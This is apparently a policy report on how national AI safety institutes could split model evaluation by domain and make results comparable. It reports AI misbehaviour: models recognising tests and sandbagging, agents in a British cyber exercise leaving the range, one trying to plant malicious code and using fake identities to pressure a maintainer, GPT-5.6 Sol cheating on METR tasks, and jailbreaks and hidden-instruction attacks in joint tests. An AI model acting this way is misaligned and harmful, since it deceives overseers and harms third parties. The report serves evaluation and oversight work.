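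METR, a research non-profit, already does much of this work. It developed the method behind AISI's time horizons and publishes its own estimates for software engineering, and one of its researchers co-authored the Hong trial. A government autonomy lead would have to offer something METR doesn't. Access to classified information would help less than in biology or cyber, because ordinary programming tasks rarely involve state secrets. The better argument for a public lead is that METR has no duty to test the models that governments care about, or to answer to ministers.

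Another weakness of autonomy tests is that the model may recognise them. Tests of ability rely on the model doing its best, and tests of behaviour rely on it acting the same way elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only during the test. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, though it had not seen them do so on their own.

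Models can work out a lot about where they are. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on whether the model knew it was being tested.

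An autonomy lead would want to read a model's reasoning, and ideally examine its internal workings, to judge whether the model noticed it was being tested. Developers may be reluctant to give a government that much access. The autonomy lead would also need access earlier than the biology and cyber leads. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that agents working inside a developer's own research systems can cause harm, and the developer may be using a model there long before releasing it publicly.

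Britain again has the most extensive public record, including tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. CAISI, the American centre, has published less on autonomy itself, although it included software engineering in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. The tasks are fairly easy to share, because most would be little use to an attacker. The results are harder for a partner to use, because they can change with the token limit or scoring rule. The partner would also need to see evidence that the model hadn't recognised the test.

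### The three domains compared

| Domain | What a lead needs | Published capacity | Ease of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Biologists, a laboratory, months of time, secret questions, models without biology filters | Britain: question sets and laboratory studies. US: access to experts across government. Private: SecureBio | Conclusions easy, evidence very hard |
| Cyber | Security engineers, simulated networks, ties to a cyber agency, models without cyber filters | Britain: narrow tasks and ranges. US: its own tests and a joint one with Britain | Easy, except for newly found flaws |
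| Autonomy | AI engineers, a supply of long tasks, the model's reasoning, early access | Britain: self-replication, AI research and sabotage tests. US: software engineering tests. Private: METR, Apollo Research | Tasks easy, results hard to interpret |

Britain appears in every row, so it is the obvious lead in all three domains, but giving it all three would defeat the purpose of dividing them. If it led only one, biology would be a sensible choice, because its laboratory studies are the hardest thing for others to copy. The American centre could then lead on cyber, where it already has published results, if its funding and leadership stabilise. No other member of the Network is an obvious choice for autonomy, though Singapore has some relevant experience from leading on fraud and data leaks in the 2025 agent exercise. Other members may have unpublicised abilities, especially in defence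 laboratories.

### A cyber test that became an autonomy test

On 28 July 2026, the security team at AISI, the British institute, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges and had run seven models on them 122 times. According to AISI, in 10 of those runs an agent left the exercise and took action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person in charge into approving it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

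AISI's choices made this possible. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but didn't specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes a similar report from a private cybersecurity tester, so the problem isn't unique to AISI.

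The published figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Those rates are hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created.

If institutes had divided the work by domain, the cyber lead would have run this test. It would have scored the agent on whether it found the hidden data in the simulated network, so the attempt to deceive a stranger wouldn't have counted. The autonomy lead would have considered that attempt the most important result, but it wouldn't have had the records. AISI could do both jobs itself. By late September, it had built a simulation to test for this behaviour and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

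Separate institutes would need a rule for such cases. The simplest would be that whoever runs an agent test reports any action outside the permitted limits to the autonomy lead, whatever the final score. But somebody has to find those actions first. AISI's security monitoring flagged the behaviour three days after it began, and staff then reviewed the runs using automated searches and expert reading. The cyber lead would have to do that work for another institute's benefit, then send abroad a record that might contain working attack code.

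Biology overlaps with autonomy in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the Hong trial, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological AI tools, from planning an experiment to running automated laboratory equipment. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting who may use the original tool offers less protection.

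The biology and autonomy leads would have to design this kind of test together, so the autonomy lead would need at least a few people whom the biology lead trusts with sensitive biological information.

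## What have the institutes tested together, and how did they split the work?

Governments have published two main kinds of joint testing. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested two commercial models shortly before their release to find out what they could do. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the Network ran three exercises, mostly to improve the tests themselves.

### Two American and British tests before release

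The two institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Before each release, they had a limited period to test the model and gave the developer their first findings. They tested Sonnet in four domains (biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards) and o1 in the first three.

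US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they each "ran independent tests" for their joint evaluation of Sonnet and worked together on method and interpretation. They used the same basic agent design and the same comparison models, and reported uncertainty in the same way. Each institute brought its own tests, but usually in the same domains, so they didn't divide the work by subject.

In the cyber tests, for example, the American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. In the software tests, the American institute asked each model to improve machine-learning programs, while the British institute set private tasks in software engineering and general reasoning.

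The results in the table come from two official summaries by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figure in brackets is the score of the best comparison model. UK AISI's cyber scores cover only challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" (one to three years of professional experience).

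| Model and domain | American score | British score |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet, cyber | 32.5% (35%) | 36% (29%) |
| Upgraded Sonnet, software | 57% (48%) | Engineering 66% (64%), reasoning 47% (35%) |
| o1, cyber | 45% (35%) | 36% (46%) |
| o1, software | 48% (49%) | Engineering 50% (67%), reasoning 57% (58%) |

The two institutes agreed that Sonnet beat the comparison models on software and o1 didn't. On cyber, they disagreed about whether each new model was ahead. The disagreement over Sonnet means little, since the American gap is a single challenge out of 40. The one over o1 is more interesting, because in the American test o1 solved everything that any comparison model had solved, plus three more challenges, all in cryptography, while in the British test it was slightly behind Sonnet, though within the margin of error.

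A government that saw only the American result would have thought o1 was a step forward in hacking, while the British result alone would have suggested it was no better than a model already on sale. The joint summary reconciles the two by concluding that o1 was roughly level with the other models except in cryptography. The difference between the results is a good argument for having two institutes test the same domain, although a split by specialty is supposed to remove that duplication.

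The o1 test also repeated part of the earlier one, because the institutes used the upgraded Sonnet as a comparison model. Sonnet's score on the American cyber challenges rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one challenge. Its score on the British apprentice-level challenges rose from 36% to 46%, which is little more than one challenge because there were only 13 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes had also adapted their agents because o1 had trouble using tools, and they warned that their error bars didn't account for changes in agent design. Even so, a partner who wanted a single score would have received two different ones from the same institute, for the same model, within about a month.

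The technical report on o1 gives two British scores for o1 on those 13 challenges, 46% in the overview and 36% in the results. The official summary uses 36%. But 36% of 13 isn't close to a whole number, so either the score isn't a simple count or one of the figures is wrong. A careful reader at the other institute could have caught the discrepancy.

### Did either institute check the other?

The two institutes apparently did not formally check each other's results. According to both technical reports, staff tried the tests on practice tasks, fixed what went wrong, ran the full set and reviewed the results, with no step in which one institute reran the other's tests. The American institute did get outside help with o1 from two other American agencies. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of its cyber runs.

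The British institute could easily have rerun Cybench, which is public. To rerun the British test, the American institute would have needed the 32 private British challenges, and the reports don't mention the British institute sharing them. The American institute did use British software for the o1 test, rebuilding Cybench around Inspect and fixing faults in some of Cybench's challenges.

The safeguard tests on Sonnet came closest to a cross-check. The American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and the British institute tried a mixture of public and private ones. Both got past the protections most of the time. Because the two teams used different methods, their agreement is better evidence than one team's result would be. However, this finding was easy to confirm, since a successful attack is almost enough to show that safeguards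 can be bypassed, and earlier research had pointed the same way. Agreement that a model's safeguards hold would have been much more valuable.

The institutes also noted that ideas of what counts as a harmful request vary between places, including Britain and the United States. If the British and American institutes need to agree on this before one can score for the other, agreement will be harder among ten institutes.

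Both institutes tested the models in biology, but only the American one published its results. It used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical research. The upgraded Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of them, but beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had the right software tools. The British institute withheld its findings on both models, though it may have shared them privately with the Americans. Britain now has the strongest public record in biology of any institute, but the two joint reports include none of its results in that field.

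### The Network's first two exercises

In the Network's small pilot exercise in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The model suited a group whose members have very different access to unreleased models, because nobody needed Meta's permission to test it. According to Adan and colleagues, the American institute ran a test in 14 languages and found that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave "input", but the pilot's report doesn't name them.

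Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025. Its main question, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), was whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages.

The institutes divided the work mostly by stage and language. Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing platform, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Japan translated the prompts and ran some tests. The members then marked the answers in languages their staff could read. Canada took Cantonese and Farsi, Kenya took Kiswahili, France took French, and Korea took Korean. Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity. France contributed a cyber benchmark it had developed internally, and Japan and Korea translated cyber benchmarks.

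Using native speakers proved useful. An AI model did the first round of marking, and it disagreed with the human markers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%. Assuming the human markers were right, Singapore would have misjudged nearly one Japanese answer in five if it had relied on the automated marking alone. There is plenty of Japanese text to train on, so an institute can't assume that automated marking works in every language with ample training text.

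Reading the answers also showed that models sometimes responded to a harmful request in Kiswahili with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions anyway, which a pass mark would hide. The two models' results in that language differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a finding about how safe AI is in Kiswahili would have depended heavily on which model the institutes picked.

Australia took part in this exercise and the next one before it had a dedicated institute. It drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, and from a university and several private groups. That is encouraging for countries with few testing staff of their own, at least where the work isn't secret.

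### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

In July 2025 nine members published the results of a third exercise, which tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the Network's largest to date. It is also the clearest example so far of a split by risk domain. Singapore led a strand on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan as a leader, but the exercise's own report doesn't. Within each strand, the members divided the work by stage.

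| Stage | Data leaks and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | UK |
| Tasks | Mostly public collections, with additions from France and Kenya | Two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode |
| Translation | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea | None reported |
| Running the models | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |
| Marking or analysis | Singapore and the six translating members | Australia, Canada, Kenya, Korea, EU AI Office |

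The United States didn't take part in this exercise, but the American centre and the British institute tested Kimi K3 together a year later. Adan and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no published Network exercise after this one. The members have since worked on a best-practice document instead.

#### Data leaks and fraud

Singapore's strand covered nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. UK AISI reports that the strand had about 1,500 tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, count 156 tasks per language, or about 1,400 in total.

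The tasks were of three kinds. In the first, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In the second, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In the third, the request was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agents worked with simulated tools, so nobody could be harmed.

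The report does not name the two models that acted as agents. Model A, the larger one, handled the tasks safely 46% of the time on average, and Model B did so 23% of the time. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates had been around 99%.

These figures reflect more than safety. For the third kind of task, an agent also failed if it couldn't use the tools, and in English agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and with 156 tasks, chance could move a score by about eight percentage points either way. The comparison with the second exercise is even less reliable, because the models and subjects had changed. The gap is so large that agents are probably harder to make safe than chatbots, but these results don't establish its exact size.

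Two other models judged whether the agent had behaved safely, based on the full record of each run. One disagreed with the human markers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, usually because the model was too lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as innocent. In another, a judge identified that the agent had begun the harmful task but still labelled the run an "outright refusal".

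Some disagreements had causes other than judge error. Human markers sometimes disagreed about the same run, and some tasks were ambiguous. It was unclear, for example, whether sending someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name counted as a leak. The second judge's developer claimed support only for English, so the judge's trouble with Telugu or Hindi is no surprise. Still, a partner who received only automated scores would have had reason to doubt roughly a quarter of them.

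Other institutes' work on Singapore's strand was the closest that any of the three exercises came to cross-checking. Australia, Japan and Korea reviewed Singapore's marking of the English tasks. Based on a lesson from the previous round, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet so that they wouldn't influence the human markers.

France found a weakness in the instructions given to the judges, which asked them to work out which of the three kinds of task they were looking at, although the organisers already knew. France wrote a version without that step and tried it on a different model, which it hosted itself.

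Korea reran the tests with other models and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one exception in the fraud tasks that it couldn't fully explain. The judges may have mislabelled failures as passes. None of this repeated Singapore's main test exactly, but it shows that a second team with its own computers can find problems the lead has missed.

#### Cybersecurity

In the British strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia all ran models, again unnamed. They first agreed a baseline so their set-ups would match, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings to see what difference it made. These included the number of attempts, the token limit, the instructions, the tools and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

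This split was efficient because three institutes could cover more settings than one and still compare their results with a common starting point. It also didn't require any institute to share anything secret, because Cybench and Intercode are public and the two models were open-source.

Most of the changes had little effect. Doubling the token limit to five million produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI warned that stronger models might benefit more. Raising the temperature made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. An institute that tuned its settings on one model and then used them for every model could therefore underrate some of them.

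Most worryingly, the models had run into faults in their virtual machines, the simulated computers they worked on, in between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed, so the institutes' setup may have caused some of the failures. The tasks could still be solved another way, and UK AISI thought that more capable models would probably have solved them.

Suppose a model solves 40 tasks out of 100 and fails 60. If faults affected 13% of the failures, or about eight tasks, the model might have scored as high as 48% without them. If faults affected 40% of the failures, or 24 tasks, it might have scored as high as 64%. The true effect is probably much smaller, since the model would have failed many of those tasks anyway. But a partner that received only the 40% score couldn't tell whether faults had lowered it much. The partner would need the records of the failed runs, or at least the lead's assurance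 that someone had read them.

Reading the records of the runs took a lot of labour. Five members analysed them, including Canada and Kenya, which had run no models in this strand. An institute without much computing power can usefully do this work, and when a result is negative, it may be more useful than another run.

### Who set the rules and who ran the models

Adan and colleagues studied all three exercises to find out which institutes had real control. Using published reports and summaries, they made one record for each of the ten members in each exercise. This gave 29 records, because the United States was absent from the third exercise. Each record covers whether the institute helped to design the evaluation, whether it ran models, how it got access to them, whether there were problems with its language and what credit it received. Three researchers coded the records independently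 and settled their differences by discussion.

Seven of the 29 records are blank because the pilot's report names only its three leads. The other 22 are broken down below, where "designed" means the institute led or added something new, such as tasks, measures or its own variations on the test.

| Institute | Ran models | Designed | Led | Exercises with a recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
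| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Britain and Singapore account for six of the eight lead roles and six of the 13 cases in which an institute ran models. Unlike the other participants, the EU AI Office designed nothing new, as far as the documents show. It ran cyber tests that others had designed.

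Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation doesn't by itself give an institute authority over it. They had seen the same pattern in African evaluation projects. Canada's similarity to Kenya persuaded them that the pattern results from how the exercises were organised, not simply from a lack of money.

The counts support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. One rich country with a small role is weak evidence about causes. Published reports also tend to describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's, so "none recorded" may sometimes mean that an institute did work nobody wrote down. The evidence is weakest for the American and EU roles in the second exercise, which the researchers rate as low. The trend is also somewhat better than the totals suggest, because four institutes ran models in the second exercise and six in the third, even though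 the third had one fewer participant.

Dividing evaluations by specialty can work even if the lead institutes run most of the tests, as long as enough other institutes can check the results. A checking institute has to be able to run models itself. In these exercises, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in strands they didn't lead, and Japan did so in a strand it led jointly. That is a reasonable pool of checkers, but they mostly ran public tasks on models that anyone could use. Running a secret biology test on an unreleased model would require security arrangements and the developer's consent, and the exercises didn't test either.

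### Agreements between pairs of institutes

The Network has published no new exercise, but pairs of its members have been signing agreements. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding on 25 May 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information about new AI abilities, risks and good ways of testing. They also plan to do joint research on how to measure and manage risks, and to support the Network's work. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement makes staff exchanges possible.

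Canada and South Korea followed in July. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI innovation and safety* (2026), their institutes will exchange information on methods, tools and evaluations, and "explore opportunities" to develop tests. Neither country has led an exercise, so their partnership doesn't depend on Britain or the United States.

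On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers security standards, information sharing, and technical cooperation. The technical cooperation includes regular exchanges about evaluation methods, but the governments have committed only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The standards in that agreement are supposed to allow "recognition" of good security practices. Mutual recognition would go further, because each institute would also accept the other's verdict on a model. An institute could agree that its partner tests properly and still want to run its own test.

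The two governments will also send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This helps because the evidence behind a biology result or a newly found software flaw is often too dangerous to send by ordinary means. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. If the most useful evidence is sent this way, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU will get the conclusions without the evidence, unless they have secure channels of their own.

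As the governments describe them, none of the three agreements assigns a domain to an institute or commits either side to accept the other's findings. Of the five steps of cooperation, they cover sharing methods and sharing results, and they allow the institutes to run tests together. Staff exchanges may turn out to be the most useful part, because someone who has spent six months on the British cyber team will know which of its results to trust, and that is hard to learn from a report.

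### Has any institute relied on another's result?

No case in this record shows an institute accepting another's finding in place of a test of its own. The closest case is the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Anthropic said the British institute had tested the model before release and shared its results with the American institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision course with OpenAI and Google*. Whether the American institute treated those results as a substitute for its own isn't public. It ran its own tests on the upgraded version, which was released that October.

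The Network's exercises did involve a weaker kind of reliance. Canada and Kenya marked and analysed answers that Singapore had produced on its own platform, so they had to trust that Singapore had run the models properly. The stakes were low, because the purpose was to learn about testing and no government was waiting to decide about a release.

Britain's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came closer to a real decision. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work. Some of them presumably couldn't test the model themselves, so the British findings may have been the best evidence they had. That is a kind of reliance, but it doesn't free staff for other work, because those countries had no test of their own to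 give up.

Governments may also rely on each other's findings without outsiders knowing. For example, a country that shares intelligence with Britain could read a classified British report on a model's biology skills, decide the testing was good enough, and cancel its own test.

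## What must be the same for results to be comparable?

Suppose the British institute reports that a new model solved 30% of its cyber tasks, and the Canadian institute wants to use that figure instead of running its own test. The Canadians would need to know which version of the model the British tested, what tools they gave it and what they counted as solving a task. Otherwise the figure may not measure what their own test would have.

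Some conditions have to match before anyone can compare two scores. Others can differ, as long as each institute writes down what it did.

| Condition | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a British cyber range twice as often as the earlier one |
| Safeguards on or off | With safeguards on, a low score may reflect refusals instead of lack of ability |
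| Prompts | A capable model may fail because it misunderstands the task |
| Tools | A model that can run code can solve tasks that it can't solve by writing text |
| Number of attempts | More attempts give the model more chances to succeed |
| Token limit | A low limit can stop a model before it finishes a long task |
| Scoring rule | Partial answers and cheating may count as successes or failures |
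| Claim being tested | "Knows how to grow a virus" and "helps a beginner grow one" need different tests |

Two institutes with identical records of a model's attempts can report different scores if they combine those attempts differently. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and gets ten independent attempts per task. Its average success rate is 30%. If a task counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the model scores about 97%. If more than half the attempts must succeed, it scores about 5%. *Best Practice*, a guide that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July 2026, names all three methods and asks evaluators to say which one they used.

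### The Network's guide, step by step

The guide is for third-party evaluators, meaning outside groups that test models for businesses or governments. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It doesn't bind the institutes, but it is the closest thing they have to an agreed method.

The evaluator first decides why to run the test and defines exactly what it should measure. If an ability has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately. A partner institute could learn little from a single "biology score" that combined recalling facts with planning experiments, because it couldn't separate the two.

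Next, the evaluator chooses a test. The guide recommends reading some of the questions by hand, checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and considering whether they were in the model's training data. It also suggests looking for tests on which others have reported results, since comparing scores makes an odd one easier to spot.

The third step is to write the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The guide treats scoring a model's outputs separately from generating them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. The prompts and settings that produce the outputs can be standardised more or less strictly, depending on the purpose of the test.

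One model might do best when told to plan before acting, while another does best with a single short instruction. Giving both the same prompt would be a fair way to compare how they respond to that prompt, but it would understate the best performance of one of them. Governments usually care about best performance, because a determined attacker would keep trying prompts until one worked.

But this freedom means that results depend partly on the evaluator's effort. A team that spends two weeks on elicitation will probably get better performance from a model than a team that spends two days. The guide therefore calls for evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. A partner could use that record to judge whether a low score came from a weak model or too little elicitation.

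Elicitation can also exaggerate a model's ability if the evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until it suits the test's questions. To prevent this, the guide recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes the prompts on 70–80% of the questions, and reports a score only on the remaining 20–30%.

The guide's advice to hold back 20–30% of a test for the final score is sensible, but it causes a problem for small tests. Cybench, the public cyber test that the American institute used in 2024, has 40 challenges. Holding back 20–30% would leave between eight and 12 for the final score, so each challenge would be worth between eight and 13 percentage points. Two institutes might also hold back different challenges and publish scores from different tests under the same name. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says evaluators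 should document their split, but institutes that wanted to compare scores would have to agree on the split beforehand.

The guide then recommends that evaluators record the temperature, though answers can vary even when it is zero, and how much reasoning they let the model do. They should also record who hosted the model, because nominally the same model can have different abilities depending on the provider. One provider might use a compressed version or let the model read less text at a time. An institute that hosts a downloadable model on its own computers runs the same risk. The guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

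The last steps are to run the test and look for faults in it. Evaluators should begin with small runs, label each version of their code and keep full records, including those of any model that marked the answers. They should read what the tested model did, especially when it failed, and report any sign that it recognised the test, though a model may notice it is being tested without saying so.

### What the guide leaves out

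The Network excludes agentic evaluations, safeguard tests, uplift studies and propensity evaluations (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It also leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results. Dividing evaluations among institutes into biology, cyber and autonomy would depend heavily on these omitted topics.

| Domain | Tests the guide covers | Important tests it leaves out |
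|---|---|---|
| Biology | Question sets on laboratory knowledge | Laboratory trials with novices |
| Cyber | Question sets on security knowledge | Attacks on practice networks |
| Autonomy | Very little | Long tasks with tools, self-replication, sabotage |

The biology lead would get the most from the guide, but only for its cheapest tests. The autonomy lead would get the least, although the guide says many of its practices also apply to agents. The members plan to fill part of this gap with their next guidance, which UK AISI says will emphasize agentic capabilities. Singapore's essay for the Network also discusses how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone, which matters for any product that gives a model tools.

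The missing guidance on how to interpret results could be harder to supply. Two governments might agree that a model outscored biologists with PhDs, but one might want to delay its release while the other thinks the score shows only that the model does well on exams. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance, which can be true even when their scores are perfectly comparable.

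### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published estimates of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differed enormously depending on the scoring rule. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

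The model often cheated. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to Research & Development World, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated before, and it calculated the horizon in three ways.

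| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

To see how the rule for counting cheating can change the estimate so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 16-hour task. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if METR leaves those attempts out and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task would seem to be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

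Each rule suits a different claim. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, but may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures whether the model could produce the required output by any means. That overstates how useful the model would be in ordinary work, where there is seldom a hidden answer to copy. Leaving out the cheating avoids scoring it either way, but it removed the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

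METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, but a government that received only one of them could easily be misled. The 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, while the 270-hour figure would mean it could do nearly seven weeks of a person's full-time work.

Two institutes that both count cheating as failure could still get different horizons if one of them warned the model more clearly. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The Network's guide explains how to prevent and detect cheating, but it doesn't set a rule for scoring it. With little extra work, an institute could publish the number of honest successes, honest failures and cheating attempts for each task, so that its partners could apply their own rule.

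An institute checking another's result would also need to know which version of the test the other used. In January, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and updated 53 of the old ones. For 26 of those, the update included a new estimate of how long the task takes a person. Since a time horizon depends on those estimates, a model's horizon could change even if the model did the same things.

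### An American draft, British software and a European code

The Network's guide refers readers to an American document, NIST AI 800-2, for much of its detail. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is voluntary, and the Network cites it as a first draft. That draft was open for comment until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Given the upheaval at CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote it, the other members would be wise to prepare to maintain this material themselves. CAISI has also published a companion document on how to state the uncertainty in a score.

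If two institutes each write their own code to send questions to a model, handle errors and save the answers, small differences between the programs can change the scores. Inspect, the British testing software, gives them the same code for this work and includes many public tests. Moonshot, from Singapore, does much the same. However, each institute still has to choose the prompts, the token limit and the number of attempts, so their results may not be comparable even if both use Inspect.

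The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than either. According to the Network's guide, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test, such as the broken virtual machines in the Network's 2025 exercise. It has external validity if the result also holds outside the test, and it is reproducible if another team can get the same result.

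These requirements could also help institutes outside the EU, such as those in the UK and Japan, since a developer could send them the same evidence it prepares for the EU. But an evaluation can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, every institute might get the same result on a cyber range with no defenders, and that result might still be little evidence of how attacks on a well-defended company would go.

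### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments, companies and civil society bodies agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says the framework would have common technical standards, tools and methods. It would focus on misuse, including in cyber and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of growing autonomy. The signatories recognise that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable.

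They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. The declaration doesn't specify what the format must contain. If it includes little more than a model's name and score, results could look comparable when they aren't. A useful format would include the conditions in the table at the start of this section.

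The repository also has a drawback, because models may be trained on public tests. For this reason, the Network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private. Canada's essay for the Network argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous datasets and ways to get around safeguards. The repository could similarly include procedures and settings but leave out the most valuable questions.

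Governments have published different lists of who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, posted a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. A report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, lists the leaders of those three countries as attending but doesn't list the countries as signatories. They may have signed late, or the Dutch list may wrongly include countries that only attended. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November.

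The difference matters because Britain coordinates the Network and has its best-funded institute. Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, appear on both lists. Australia, the EU, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States appear on neither, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Al Bayan reports that no official EU representatives attended.

Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed. Google, Meta and China did not. Developers that signed agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. That seems to leave them free to decide who tests their models and when.

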